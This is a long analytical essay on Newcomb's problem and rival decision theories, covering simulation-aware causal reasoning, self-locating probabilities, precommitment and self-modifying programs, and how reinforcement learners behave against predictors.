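The best argument for the other reading is that a program's act is just what its computation returns, whereas a person may feel that she first decides and then acts. Supposing that a program acts differently while its output stays the same means supposing a malfunction, and that would be an odd way to choose. An ordinary causal reasoner could see this without learning any new theory, and could decide to consider different outputs instead of different acts.

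An ordinary causal reasoner would still have to decide which output to vary. The run at eight produces an output at eight, and the reasoner can vary that while leaving the run at seven alone. Under TDT, it would instead vary the result of the abstract computation, which both runs share. The 2010 commenter objected to this step. He thought people were confusing themselves with the whole class of identical computations, when each of them is only one member of it. The calculator example doesn't address his objection, because it shows only that one output is evidence about the other. An ordinary causal reasoner could therefore learn on its own to draw TDT's node, but it would need a further rule to choose as if it were setting that node.

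Another participant asked how one of these identical computations could tell itself apart from the others. The commenter replied that you are still a particular one of them, even if you don't know which. This reply is enough to defend CDT's rule, but Andy still can't tell whether it is seven o'clock or eight.

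## What if the reasoner suspects it is the predictor's simulation?

If Andy can't tell whether it is seven o'clock or eight, he may be the copy. The copy's choice is an ordinary cause of what the predictor puts in the real box, so a causal reasoner that takes this possibility seriously has a reason to take one box, without needing a variable for an abstract computation.

Let p be the probability it gives to being the copy. If it is the copy, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the real player's box, whatever the real player goes on to do. If it is the real player, the contents are fixed and taking one box costs $1,000. The net causal value of one-boxing is therefore

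1,000,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 1,001,000p − 1,000

This is positive when p exceeds 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%.

| Probability p of being the copy | Net value of one-boxing |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.1% | $1 |
| 1% | $9,010 |
| 25% | $249,250 |
| 50% | $499,500 |

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that this reasoner controls either the forecast or the real choice, without knowing which, whereas under theories like TDT the agent chooses as if it controlled both together.

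The dominance argument for taking both boxes no longer applies, because the reasoner doesn't know that the contents are settled. Appealing to the friend who can see into the closed box doesn't support taking both either. Radford Neal remarks in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) that if you are in a simulation, your friend may not be there, and that if he is there and understands the situation, he will advise you to take one box.

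Making the box transparent may not change the answer. Suppose the predictor shows the copy a full box and fills the real one only if the copy leaves the thousand. A reasoner that sees a million dollars may be the copy looking at simulated money, so at p = 1/2 it leaves the thousand, a choice Gibbard and Harper considered absurd.

### Does an accurate predictor have to run a copy?

Neal had written a paper on this idea about twenty years earlier, but the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached it independently in a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He points out that you could base your choice on any detail of your life. His imaginary player takes one box because a few words connected with a remembered summer-camp counsellor have an odd number of letters. A predictor that never fails must be able to follow such a train of thought,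 so Aaronson argues that it must be able to predict everything else about you too. Since he defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, he concludes that the predictor's model of you amounts to another you.

Readers of the post objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. One added that people have limited computing power and can't really base a decision on whatever aspect of their experience they like. Aaronson conceded part of this in a lecture on free will, *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, where he agreed with a student that a limited set of data would predict people very well most of the time. He had once written a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next, with 70% to 80% accuracy. He couldn't beat it himself, although he knew how it worked.

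That concession matters because a program as crude as Aaronson's would give no player reason to think it was running a copy of him, yet if it predicted box choices as well as it predicted key presses, it would be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices. The argument is much stronger for a predictor that is almost never wrong about people who think hard before choosing.

Another reader noticed that the argument could undermine itself. If it became famous and everyone accepted it, a predictor could just check whether a player knew it instead of using a copy. A player who realised this would take both boxes.

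### How the forecast's method changes the choice

The commenter in *Open Thread September, Part 3* illustrated his second question with a predictor and a player that are two programs on one computer. The predictor starts a copy of the player and falsely tells the copy that it has already predicted the choice. It watches what the copy does, then plays the real game with the original. He thought that only a full simulation would work for some complex players. If a player always makes the same choice, the predictor can read its source code instead.

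For a causal reasoner the method makes all the difference:

| How the predictor makes its forecast | Could the reasoner be the copy? | Choice under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Personality test in childhood, or DNA at birth | No | Both boxes |
| Reading the source code without running it | No | Both boxes |
| Running one faithful copy | Yes | One box |
| Running a faithful copy, then adding random errors | Yes | One box, unless errors are nearly as common as correct forecasts |

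If the predictor relies on a childhood test, making the prediction involves nobody who is now wondering which box to take. The case is less clear if the predictor reads the reasoner's source code, because working out what a complicated program will do may require running it or something very like it. But if the predictor finds a short proof that the program returns "both", it hasn't created a second player.

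Random errors do little to weaken the case for one-boxing. Neal (2006) describes a predictor whose simulation is highly accurate but whose careless assistant sometimes fills the wrong box. If the assistant's mistakes leave the predictor with accuracy r, a copy that takes one box raises the chance of a full real box from 1 − r to r. At p = 1/2 the net value of one-boxing is 500,000(2r − 1) − 500, which is positive when r exceeds 0.5005, the same threshold as for EDT. Errors inside the simulation are more damaging. If the simulation goes wrong whenever a player thinks of a particular argument, a player who has thought of that argument has less reason to believe that a faithful copy of him exists.

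Suppose a reasoner doesn't know the predictor's method. It thinks there is only a 1% chance that the predictor runs a copy of it, and is otherwise sure that the forecast came from its source code or a childhood test. One-boxing still comes out at least $4,000 ahead on any of the usual estimates of p. A predictor that reads the code will see that this reasoner takes one box, and will fill the opaque box without running a copy. So a slight suspicion can earn a causal reasoner the million even when the suspicion is false. If the forecast came from the childhood test, the suspicion costs the reasoner $1,000.

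The same reasoner still handles ordinary problems correctly. It takes both boxes when it knows the predictor is guessing. It also chews gum in the chewing-gum problem, because nobody simulated it to decide who would carry the gene.

### Whose money does the copy want?

A copy that cares only about itself has no reason to fill someone else's box. Neal therefore supposes that the simulated player has sympathy for the real one, or that both plan to give the money to charity. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post that reached the argument independently of Neal and Aaronson, makes the same assumption and acknowledges that the theory may fail on this point.

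In the discussion under *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, a reader asked what the simulated player finds in its box. Aaronson defended the assumption that the simulated player wants the real player to get the money. He answered that knowing you may be a simulation should change what you do but not what you want. He saw that this conflicts with a puzzle by Adam Elga, in which Dr Evil, safe on a moon base, learns that his enemies have made an exact replica of him and will punish the replica unless it surrenders. The threat works on Dr Evil only if he would care about his own welfare if he were the replica. Aaronson suggested that the cases might differ because Newcomb's problem doesn't specify what the simulated player wants.

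One-boxing can be the better choice even if the copy cares only a little about the real player. Suppose the copy can enjoy its simulated money, and values each dollar for the real player as much as c dollars of its own. Taking one box costs the reasoner $1,000 whichever player it is, and gains the equivalent of $1,000,000c if it is the copy. If it is equally likely to be either player (p = 1/2), one-boxing has the higher expected value when c is above 0.002, or a fifth of a cent per dollar. A completely selfish reasoner (c = 0) takes both boxes at any p.

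Whether this suspicion leads an AI to one-box depends on how its designer wrote the goal. If the goal is to increase the balance of a particular bank account, a simulated copy of the program has the same goal and will one-box to try to get the real box filled. If the goal is to maximise the reward signal that the running program itself receives, the copy has nothing to gain from one-boxing.

### Taylor's result

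So far p has been whatever the reasoner happens to believe, but philosophers disagree about how to set it. They call the uncertainty self-locating because the reasoner may know everything about the world except its own place in it.

Cooper and colleagues give an example with a predictor that is 75% accurate. It flips a coin. On tails it simulates the player and follows the copy's choice, and on heads it fills the box at random. There is always a real player, but there is a copy only on tails. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and split it between the copy and the real player, so p is 1/4. "Thirders" give equal weight to the real player on heads, the real player on tails and the copy, so p is 1/3. (The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides whether experimenters wake someone once or twice, with no memory of the earlier waking.)

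Both values are far above 0.1%, so thirders and halfers both one-box here, but they can disagree when the predictor is very weak. If the predictor runs a copy with probability x and otherwise guesses, its accuracy is (1 + x)/2. A thirder one-boxes when the accuracy exceeds 0.5005, which is also the point at which one-boxing becomes the better policy, while a halfer does so only above about 0.501.

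The thirder's success is an instance of a general theorem. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Jessica Taylor, 2016) proves a version of it. In that paper's setting, an agent without memory moves through a series of states and acts only on what it currently sees. Being the copy and being the real player are two states that look the same to the agent. SIA, the self-indication assumption, is the general form of the thirder's rule. Among the states that look like the present one, it makes the probability of being in each proportional to the number of times the agent should expect to pass through it.

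Taylor calls a policy locally optimal if every act an agent ever takes under it has the highest causal value available, with states weighted by SIA and the policy held fixed at all other steps. Others call such a policy *ratifiable*, because an agent that expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it. She proves that the policy with the highest expected value, judged from the start, which updateless decision theory would pick, is always ratifiable.

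The proof starts with a policy that sometimes takes a worse act when a better one is available. Moving a tiny amount of probability from the worse act to the better one changes total expected value by that amount times a sum over the states that look alike. Each state counts in the sum as often as the agent visits it. SIA uses the same weights, so the sum is positive and the original policy can't have been the best. Cooper and colleagues credit the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein with an earlier proof, from 1997, for agents and their exact copies.

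The converse of the theorem is false. With one faithful copy this doesn't matter, because SIA gives p = 1/2 and one-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. But suppose the predictor runs three copies and follows the majority, and the reasoner expects always to take both boxes. If it is a copy, the other two will outvote it, so its choice changes nothing. If it is the real player, taking one box costs it $1,000. It therefore has no reason to switch, and keeps getting $1,000.

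The best policy against this predictor is to take one box about 99.98% of the time. If a single simulated copy takes both boxes, the others will nearly always outvote it, while a real player who takes both collects an extra $1,000. This policy therefore earns about eight cents more on average than always taking one box. Neal also finds that randomising may be best when a predictor combines several unreliable simulations. So the 2010 commenter's guess that ordinary causal reasoning would lead to a mixed strategy is right for some predictors.

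So CDT with SIA permits the best policy but doesn't always lead the agent to it. An agent that starts with the wrong expectation about itself can be stuck with a much worse policy.

### Is this ordinary uncertainty?

Under the post on simulation-aware CDT, a critic objected that CDT can't accept that a choice affects an earlier prediction. The author replied by laying out the order of events, in which every cause comes before its effect. The predictor scans the player, runs the copy, sees its choice, fills the boxes, and only then meets the real player. Another participant compared the reasoner to someone who knows from family lore that she descends from a famous person, but not whether she is the grandchild or the great-grandchild. People also act without knowing whether someone else has already decided, as when an applicant sends an employer one more reference in case it isn't too late.

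These comparisons seem right about the decision rule. The reasoner lists the situations it might be in, works out what its act would cause in each, and weights the results by probability, just as CDT requires. How to set p is disputed, but in Newcomb's problem the reasoner need not settle the dispute as long as every serious answer is above 0.1%.

The reasoner must be able to doubt what it hears. The rules of Newcomb's problem state that the predictor has already acted. A reasoner certain of this concludes that it isn't the copy, so p is zero and it takes both boxes. The copy hears the same statement, which is false in its case. Neal acknowledges that some people will think this breaks the conditions of the problem. But a program that knows others can copy it, and has learned how the predictor works, has good evidence that it will hear false statements of this kind in some of its runs. It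 can reach that conclusion by reasoning as it would about any unreliable report.

Cooper and colleagues also suggest, more boldly, that even if the predictor runs no simulation, the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction, because the prediction will match its act. They show how to assign self-locating probabilities on this basis so that the best policy is always ratifiable, provided that the forecast varies smoothly with the agent's policy. They also prove that for some forecasts that jump, no reasonable assignment always works. Identifying with the prediction does look like a special component, because the reasoner is following an instruction about what to count as itself, rather than using evidence about how many players there are, as it can when it suspects a simulation.

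A convinced two-boxer can accept the simulation argument without abandoning causal decision theory (CDT). Neal accepts it and concludes that CDT is right in every version of the problem. The reasoner takes one box only as long as it thinks it might be the copy. If Andy found proof that it was eight o'clock, and knew that the copy had seen no such proof, he would take both boxes.

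## Will a causal reasoner make itself a one-boxer in advance?

A causal reasoner that knows the predictor has finished takes both boxes. But if the predictor has not yet examined the reasoner, the reasoner may still be able to change what the predictor will find. Yudkowsky imagines people who live among chocolate-chip cookies and other temptations and have evolved the ability to make resolutions they cannot later reconsider. When such a person resolves to take only the closed box, the predictor notices and puts the million in. The resolution is an ordinary cause of the box being full, so CDT recommends making it. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky, reports that even causal decision theorists agree about this.

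With a perfect predictor, an agent that has resolved to one-box gets $1,000,000 and a causal reasoner that hasn't gets $1,000, so resolving in advance gains $999,000. Resolving after the predictor has examined the agent only loses the agent $1,000. If the predictor is fallible, resolving in advance raises the expected payoff when the predictor's accuracy r exceeds 0.5005, so CDT in advance has the same accuracy threshold as EDT.

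An agent may not know whether the predictor has already examined it. With a perfect predictor, resolving to one-box is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.1% chance that the examination is still to come, the same threshold as in Bostrom's variant. Even an agent that sees a one-in-a-million chance of ever meeting such a predictor should pay up to about a dollar to bind itself beforehand.

A plan to one-box isn't enough if the agent can reconsider it, because a causal reasoner would drop it on reaching the boxes and a good predictor would have foreseen that. Barnes therefore thought that the ideal strategy is to acquire a disposition that makes one-boxing inevitable, though he held that one-boxing is never the rational act.

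### Why nobody needs to swear off gum

In 1969, Nozick challenged one-boxers to explain why they reject dominance reasoning in Newcomb's problem but accept it in cases like the gum. Gibbard and Harper thought the two kinds of case have the same structure. Yudkowsky points to a difference that a causalist can accept. Someone who expects an offer of gum has no reason to commit in advance to refusing it, because the commitment won't change her genes.

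He also describes Newcomb's Soda, a case in which an evidential reasoner would want to bind itself. Researchers give you one of two sodas at random, without telling you which. One produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it will later receive $1,000,000. The other produces a desire for vanilla and brings no prize. You then choose an ice cream, and choosing vanilla earns you $1,000. Of the people who chose each flavour, 90% had drunk the matching soda.

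| | Value of choosing chocolate | Value of choosing vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, after the soda | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| EDT, binding itself before the soda | $500,000 | $501,000 |

A choice made beforehand is no evidence about which soda you will get, so an evidential reasoner would bind itself to vanilla, though it would choose chocolate if it waited. CDT recommends vanilla at both times. Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. Three would take one box, and all four chose vanilla. The sample is tiny, as he says, but those three chose on the spot what they would have wanted to bind themselves to in advance. Neither EDT nor CDT does this in both problems.

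### What the agent turns itself into

A computer program may be able to bind itself by rewriting its own code. Suppose that a causal reasoner does this at 7 p.m. and considers what each possible new program would cause from then on. A program that one-boxes will lead a predictor that examines it at 8 p.m. to fill the box. But if a predictor examined the old program at 6 p.m., nothing written at 7 can affect that predictor's forecast, and a program that takes both boxes will collect $1,000 more. The reasoner therefore writes a program whose choice depends on the time of the examination:

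| Time of the examination | Effect of the 7 p.m. rewrite on the closed box | What the new program takes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 p.m. | None | Both boxes |
| 8 p.m. | It will be full | One box |

If the 6 p.m. predictor could foresee the rewrite, it also foresaw that the new program would take both boxes, so it left the closed box empty. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* calls the rewritten program "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT".

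In a LessWrong discussion of this agent, one participant saw no reason for it to treat the 6 p.m. predictor differently, since that predictor knows the agent will rewrite itself and will fill the box if the new program one-boxes in every case. A defender of TDT answered that at 7 p.m. a causal reasoner considers only what its rewriting will cause, and the rewriting can't cause anything at 6 p.m. If the agent reasoned that the predictor must already have foreseen the rewrite, it would already be following TDT and would have no need to change.

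The participants traced their disagreement to how much the old program can control the new one. Suppose the only rewrite available is a program that always one-boxes. A causal reasoner will accept it if the chance that the examination is still to come is more than about one in a thousand. The 6 p.m. predictor foresees this and fills the box, so the agent gets the million from both predictors. If the agent can also write an exception for earlier examinations, it does so to gain an extra $1,000. The 6 p.m. predictor then leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000 from that game instead of $1,000,000.

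Rewriting itself again at 9 p.m. won't help. The new program considers only what the 7 p.m. rewrite could have caused, so it too calculates that one-boxing would lose $1,000 with the 6 p.m. predictor. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an encyclopedia-style article named after this kind of successor, adds that any further agents it creates will also treat 7 p.m. as the cutoff. An earlier rewrite would have moved the cutoff earlier, but a predictor may have seen the code before the program first ran.

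### Copies and blackmail

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) examines the same limit with a prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. A causal reasoner learns that someone is about to copy it and make it play against the copy. If, before the copying, it rewrites itself to cooperate, the copy will cooperate too, and it will get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, rewriting itself would change only one of the players and lower its own payoff by 1 whatever the copy does, so it refuses, even though its preferences haven't changed.

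Soares and Fallenstein conclude that to identify the best act, an agent needs both preferences and a way to work out what would follow from each act. A causal reasoner works this out starting from the present moment, and as time passes, it can influence fewer events. If it modifies itself, it fixes that starting point at the time of the modification, but it doesn't regain the influence it had already lost.

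They think this matters because anyone who obtains the original source code can set up a problem that began before the rewrite. In their Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher has a copy of the code of a wealthy stock-trading AI. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. The cautious researcher will release it only after confirming from the code that the AI will pay. The AI knows all this and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides.

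The AI would do best to make itself unable to pay, since the researcher would foresee this and hold back the virus. But a causal reasoner declines to do this. It treats the researcher's forecast as depending on another instance of its program, which rewriting itself can't affect. If that instance refuses to pay, there will be no virus and the rewrite is useless. If that instance pays, the virus will come anyway, and paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. According to Soares and Fallenstein, such an agent might even spend up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

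The problem is less hopeless if the researcher runs the code instead of only reading it, because the AI might then be the simulated instance. If it is, refusing to pay saves the real AI $100 million, and if it isn't, refusing costs at most $50 million. At even odds, a causal reasoner that cares about the real AI's money should accept the rewrite.

### Parfit's hitchhiker and the moment when it is too late

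The man in Parfit's desert case also needs to bind himself before the driver judges whether he will pay her once he is home. Suppose the payment is $100, he values the rescue at $1,000,000, and she judges such intentions correctly 99% of the time. If he binds himself to pay, he can expect 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $100) = $989,901. If he doesn't, he can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, because she wrongly trusts him 1% of the time.

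EDT doesn't help him once he is home, because he already knows that he is safe and paying would tell him nothing new. *Ingredients* therefore lists this as a problem on which EDT and CDT both lose. An early commitment rescues followers of either theory, but for a causal reasoner the timing is crucial:

| When the man gets the chance to bind himself | What binding himself causes | Choice under CDT |
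|---|---|---|
| Before the driver looks at him | A rescue, very probably, and a payment of $100 | Bind himself |
| After she has made up her mind to take him home | A payment of $100 | Stay unbound |
| In the desert, when she will go only by what he wrote years ago | A payment of $100 if she takes him | Stay unbound |

A participant in LessWrong's self-modification thread claimed that a self-modifying causal reasoner loses in this problem. That is false in the first row but true in the last, where the man's power to rewrite himself comes too late to affect the driver's judgement.

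The last row comes from a reply to Chappell's LessWrong post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* (2010). The reply asks readers to state now what they would do if they were stranded in the desert and the driver could search for their names online. Anyone who writes that he wouldn't pay may die there. Someone who applies CDT to his statements as well as his acts will write that he would pay, and secretly plan not to. He has no causal reason to become someone who really would pay unless the driver can detect the lie.

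### Does the wish to change show a fault in CDT?

Yudkowsky calls a decision rule reflectively inconsistent if an agent that follows it wishes that it followed a different one. A causal reasoner that expects to play Newcomb's game has this wish, because it calculates that it would earn more with a modified program. Yudkowsky thinks this counts against CDT, but he doesn't say that every such wish reveals a fault. In one of his cases, a superintelligence will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes purely by alphabetical order. Any sensible agent that could rewrite itself would make itself choose alphabetically in that case. Yudkowsky disregards the case because the outcome depends on how you reach your choice, so unlike Newcomb's problem, it isn't decision-determined.

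Causalists can answer that the reasoner never really changes its mind. Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast because he knows the Sirens' song will change what he wants. The causal reasoner, by contrast, prefers more money to less both before the prediction and in front of the boxes, and it binds itself only to influence the predictor. Yudkowsky replies that players who decide on the spot to take one box find the million just as often as players who bound themselves the day before, so nobody should have to pay for a binding device. A causalist will say that the players who bound themselves caused the million to be there, while the others merely received it. Both sides accept these facts, and Yudkowsky admits that his argument so far hasn't shown why results should matter more than causes.

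Pruss (2010), in *Is there a cost to two-boxing in Newcomb cases?*, suggests that every theory faces this problem in some case. He imagines an evil two-boxing philosopher who becomes a dictator and kills everyone who isn't disposed to take both boxes. One-boxers in that country would wish they had the causalist's disposition. But a follower of TDT who knew about the dictator could take both boxes without changing theory, because followers of TDT consider everything that their disposition leads to. The example would be stronger if the dictator killed people for following TDT, whatever they chose, but then it would resemble the alphabetical case.

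A commenter on *Ingredients* found a harder case for TDT. You submit a program to play one prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays 5 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets nothing. Your program's opponent follows TDT and thinks it equally likely to be facing another TDT program or yours. If the opponent cooperates, the other TDT program will too, so its expected payoff is at least 2.5 whatever your program does. If it defects and your program follows CDT, it gets 1 against either program. So it cooperates even with a CDT program, which defects and earns you 6, while a TDT program would have earned you 5. A follower of TDT would therefore rewrite itself before playing if it could. Yudkowsky answered that the theory covers only problems in which others respond to what you choose, whereas these opponents respond to how your choice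 depends on theirs. That seems a fair description of the game, but then the charge of reflective inconsistency is only as strong as the case for leaving such games out.

Chappell accepts that the one-boxer's disposition is worth having but denies that this makes one-boxing rational. He adapts a story that Parfit used against David Gauthier, who judged acts by the dispositions behind them. Tom will carry out his threats at any cost, and others can see this about him. He straps on a bomb and makes his neighbour Joe shine his shoes. Joe then takes a pill that makes him ignore threats at any cost. Tom can see the change and leaves him alone, but one day he has a mental glitch and threatens Joe again. Joe ignores him, and the bomb kills them both. Chappell says that taking the pill was sensible but ignoring the last threat was disastrous.

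One reader answered that Joe should have chosen a better disposition, one that ignores threats except those that plainly come from a glitch. Tom's glitches don't depend on Joe's disposition, so this exception wouldn't encourage any threats. But a one-boxer can't make an exception for cases where the contents are already settled, because they are always settled before the choice. Someone with that disposition would take both boxes, and the predictor would expect this. Chappell's story therefore shows that a good disposition can lead to a terrible act, but not whether one-boxing is an example.

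Christopher Meacham (2010) goes further than Chappell towards the one-boxers. He suggests that if we expect one theory's followers to be generally richer than another's, we have some reason to prefer that theory. He also proposed a rule under which an agent acts as it would earlier have bound itself to act, whether or not it had the chance. An agent that follows such a rule from a time before the examination takes one box without rewriting anything. An ordinary causal reasoner would need this rule added, because it stops caring about commitments it never made. Soares and Fallenstein find that if CDT chooses among whole policies in this spirit, but still rates each policy by its causal effects, it refuses to pay when its commitment could have influenced the blackmailer but still pays in Retro Blackmail.

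Barnes and Yudkowsky would both send an agent to the predictor with a disposition to one-box. If the agent acquires that disposition before the predictor examines it, they disagree only about the word "rational", which some LessWrong users therefore took to be their whole disagreement. But if the predictor has already examined the agent, Barnes's rational agent has no reason to acquire the disposition and takes both boxes, while Yudkowsky's takes one.

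### What the agent needs beforehand

To make itself a one-boxer, a causal reasoner must predict its own later choices and see that somebody else will respond to them. It already needs both abilities to deal with lenders and employers. It also needs a way to bind itself, and people often have to rely on something external for this, such as a contract. The philosopher Edward McClennen, whom Yudkowsky discusses, describes a game in which a player expects a payoff of 2 because the other player rightly distrusts her. If she could bind herself by giving up 0.2, she would get 2.8. But the other player must know that she has bound herself, and a private resolution might not convince anyone. This difficulty doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor can read minds.

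To make itself a one-boxer, the reasoner must also care more about the money than about its way of thinking. Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent so proud of its clear reasoning that no bribe could make it behave as though its choice affected what is in the closed box. Such an agent would refuse to rewrite itself and would not regret refusing.

A causal reasoner need not foresee Newcomb's problem in particular. One participant in the self-modification thread pointed out that an agent that expects problems of this general kind will want the most general commitment it can make. No commitment can protect it from arbitrary punishment for being a particular program. But if others respond only to what a program chooses, the agent can bind itself to whatever choices do best, including in problems nobody has described to it yet.

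An agent that has never considered such problems is worse off. The commenter who imagined one meeting Omega on a walk wondered whether it could still reason its way to one-boxing. It might search its possible actions, notice that becoming a one-boxer correlates with a higher payoff, and change itself on the spot. Another participant replied that, by the agent's present theory, the change would raise its payoff in every later game but not in this one, because the predictor has already decided. Only an evidential reasoner would act on the correlation anyway. The causal reasoner therefore takes both boxes and gets $1,000. If it expects to meet another predictor, it then makes itself a one-boxer.

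## Can a learning system find one-boxing from rewards?

An agent that plays many times may not need a theory about predictors, because it can learn from its rewards which choice earns more. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that builds such agents. The simplest ones use value learning, in which the agent keeps an average of its rewards for each act and usually takes the act with the higher average. It occasionally tries the other act to keep both averages up to date. It can do this without a causal graph and without being told that there is a predictor.

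What a learning system learns depends on what the predictor can foresee. Some predictors foresee the act itself, even if the agent picks it at random, while others know only the agent's policy, including the probability p that the agent takes one box.

### A predictor that foresees each act

Suppose the forecast matches the agent's act with probability r. Over many plays, the average reward for one-boxing approaches 1,000,000r, and the average for two-boxing approaches 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r. EDT assigns the two acts these same values, so the agent learns to one-box when r exceeds 0.5005. When the predictor is only guessing, the agent learns to take both boxes. It therefore passes the gradual test that the 2010 commenter asked for without being told anything about predictors.

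Learning is very slow close to the threshold. A single play pays either about a million dollars or next to nothing, so luck has a large effect on each act's average payoff. The last column below shows how many times the agent must try each act before the expected gap between the two averages is twice its standard error, a measure of how much the gap varies by chance.

| Accuracy r | Average for one-boxing | Average for two-boxing | Trials of each act |
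|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 0.501 | $501,000 | $500,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 0.51 | $510,000 | $491,000 | 5,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | 50 |

Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran standard learning algorithms on a version of this game. They thought a problem like Newcomb's was a better model of vehicles' interactions with people than the prisoner's dilemma. The algorithms found the choice with the higher expected reward without any modification.

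This result is less surprising than it looks. As Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) remark in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, a predictor whose guesses match the learner's choices with a fixed accuracy gives the learner an ordinary problem, in which the reward depends only on what the learner chooses. The learner's random experiments also amount to Price's coin test. This predictor passes that test, so a causal reasoner who trusted the test would take one box too.

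The two approaches can lead to different choices when the agent is a program. Programs usually make their "random" choices by calculating from a starting number, called a seed. A predictor that knows the seed can repeat the calculation and foresee every experiment. A causalist who knew this would call the seed a common cause of the act and the forecast, and would still take both boxes. The value learner uses only past rewards, which have been higher for one-boxing, so it one-boxes.

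So far the reward has been the money in the boxes. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, who rates acts by their expected value. What the agent does then depends on both its own decision theory and the overseer's. An overseer who follows CDT and scores each act before looking in the box will always give two-boxing 1,000 points more than one-boxing, so a value learner will take both boxes even if the predictor is 99% accurate. If the overseer instead follows EDT, one-boxing scores 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000, so the same learner takes one box.

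### A predictor that knows only the policy

Now suppose the predictor can read the agent's policy but can't foresee its random choices. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the box with probability p. The agent's act on a particular play gives no further evidence about the contents, so one-boxing pays 1,000,000p on average and two-boxing pays 1,000 more.

A careful learner might hold p fixed while it measures both averages, move p a little towards the better act, and then measure again. If it starts at p = 0.5, one-boxing pays $500,000 on average and two-boxing $501,000, so it lowers p. The box is then full less often, so both averages fall, but two-boxing still pays $1,000 more. The learner keeps lowering p until it always takes both boxes and gets $1,000 a play.

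| Probability p of one-boxing | Average for one-boxing | Average for two-boxing | Average over all plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | $750,000 | $751,000 | $750,250 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.25 | $250,000 | $251,000 | $250,750 |
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

(With these prizes the learner would need millions of plays to see a lead of $1,000 through the noise. If the open box held half as much as the closed one, a few dozen plays would be enough.)

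At every step, the learner correctly judges which act pays more under its current policy. It loses because each change to its policy also changes what the predictor does, and the learner never compares its rewards before and after a change.

Bell and colleagues think policy-reading is the more realistic assumption for AI systems, because someone with a program's source code may know its probabilities without being able to foresee each draw. In their example, an autonomous car decides at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively that day. Other drivers can't tell which, so they behave the same way around it either way, and the experiment may well show that careful driving is better. But if a company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn that they can cut in front of them. Journalists and researchers have already reported drivers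 bullying timid autonomous cars. The experiment compared acts under one policy, so it couldn't show how people would respond to a new one.

### Where a value learner can settle

Bell and colleagues study the general class of such problems, in which the rewards and the next state of the world may depend on the agent's policy as well as its act. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads the policy, as in the example above, but the prizes are smaller. One-boxing pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing, while two-boxing pays 15 with probability p and otherwise 5.

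They prove that if a value learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, which means that every act it takes is the best available while the agent follows it. They assume that the learner ends up almost always taking the act it rates highest, and that its ratings become accurate if its policy settles. With the usual prizes, the argument against settling on one-boxing goes as follows:

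1. Suppose that the agent settles on taking one box, and tries both boxes more and more rarely but never stops.
2. The predictor reads this policy and almost always fills the box, so the average for one-boxing approaches $1,000,000.
3. The agent's experiments with both boxes also find the box full, so the average for two-boxing approaches $1,001,000.
4. The agent would then usually take both boxes, so it hasn't settled on one.

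An agent that has settled on two-boxing has no such reason to switch. Two-boxing pays it $1,000, and its rare experiments with one-boxing pay almost nothing. Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable policy in the game.

The result depends on the agent continuing to experiment. If it stops trying both boxes, it may one-box forever because it never finds out about the extra $1,000. Bell and colleagues show that such a learner need only meet the weaker condition that all the acts it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same act meets this condition, so the learner could also get stuck two-boxing.

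They also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds smoothly to changes in policy, but a learner doesn't always find it. Their experiments use other games, including a version of the story about Death's appointment book. The agent scores 10 for avoiding Death, 5 for meeting him in Aleppo and 0 for meeting him in Damascus. Death knows the agent's policy but not where it will go on a given day. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. Learners that chose at random but favoured the act they rated higher reliably found this policy if they reduced the randomness slowly enough.

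In another game, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses its moves with the same probabilities as the agent, and the penalty for a loss is ten times the reward for a win. The learners kept changing their favourite move, and the cycles grew longer and longer for those that nearly always played their top-rated move. Bell and colleagues suspect that such learners never settle, but couldn't prove it.

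### A learner that one-boxes without settling

A value learner might also fail to settle on one choice in Newcomb's problem, and this can earn it a lot of money. Take an agent that averages all the rewards it has received from each act. It chooses the act with the higher average 99% of the time and the other act 1% of the time. Suppose it has mostly taken one box but has taken both 100 times. Its averages are $990,000 for one-boxing and $991,000 for two-boxing, so it switches its usual choice to two-boxing.

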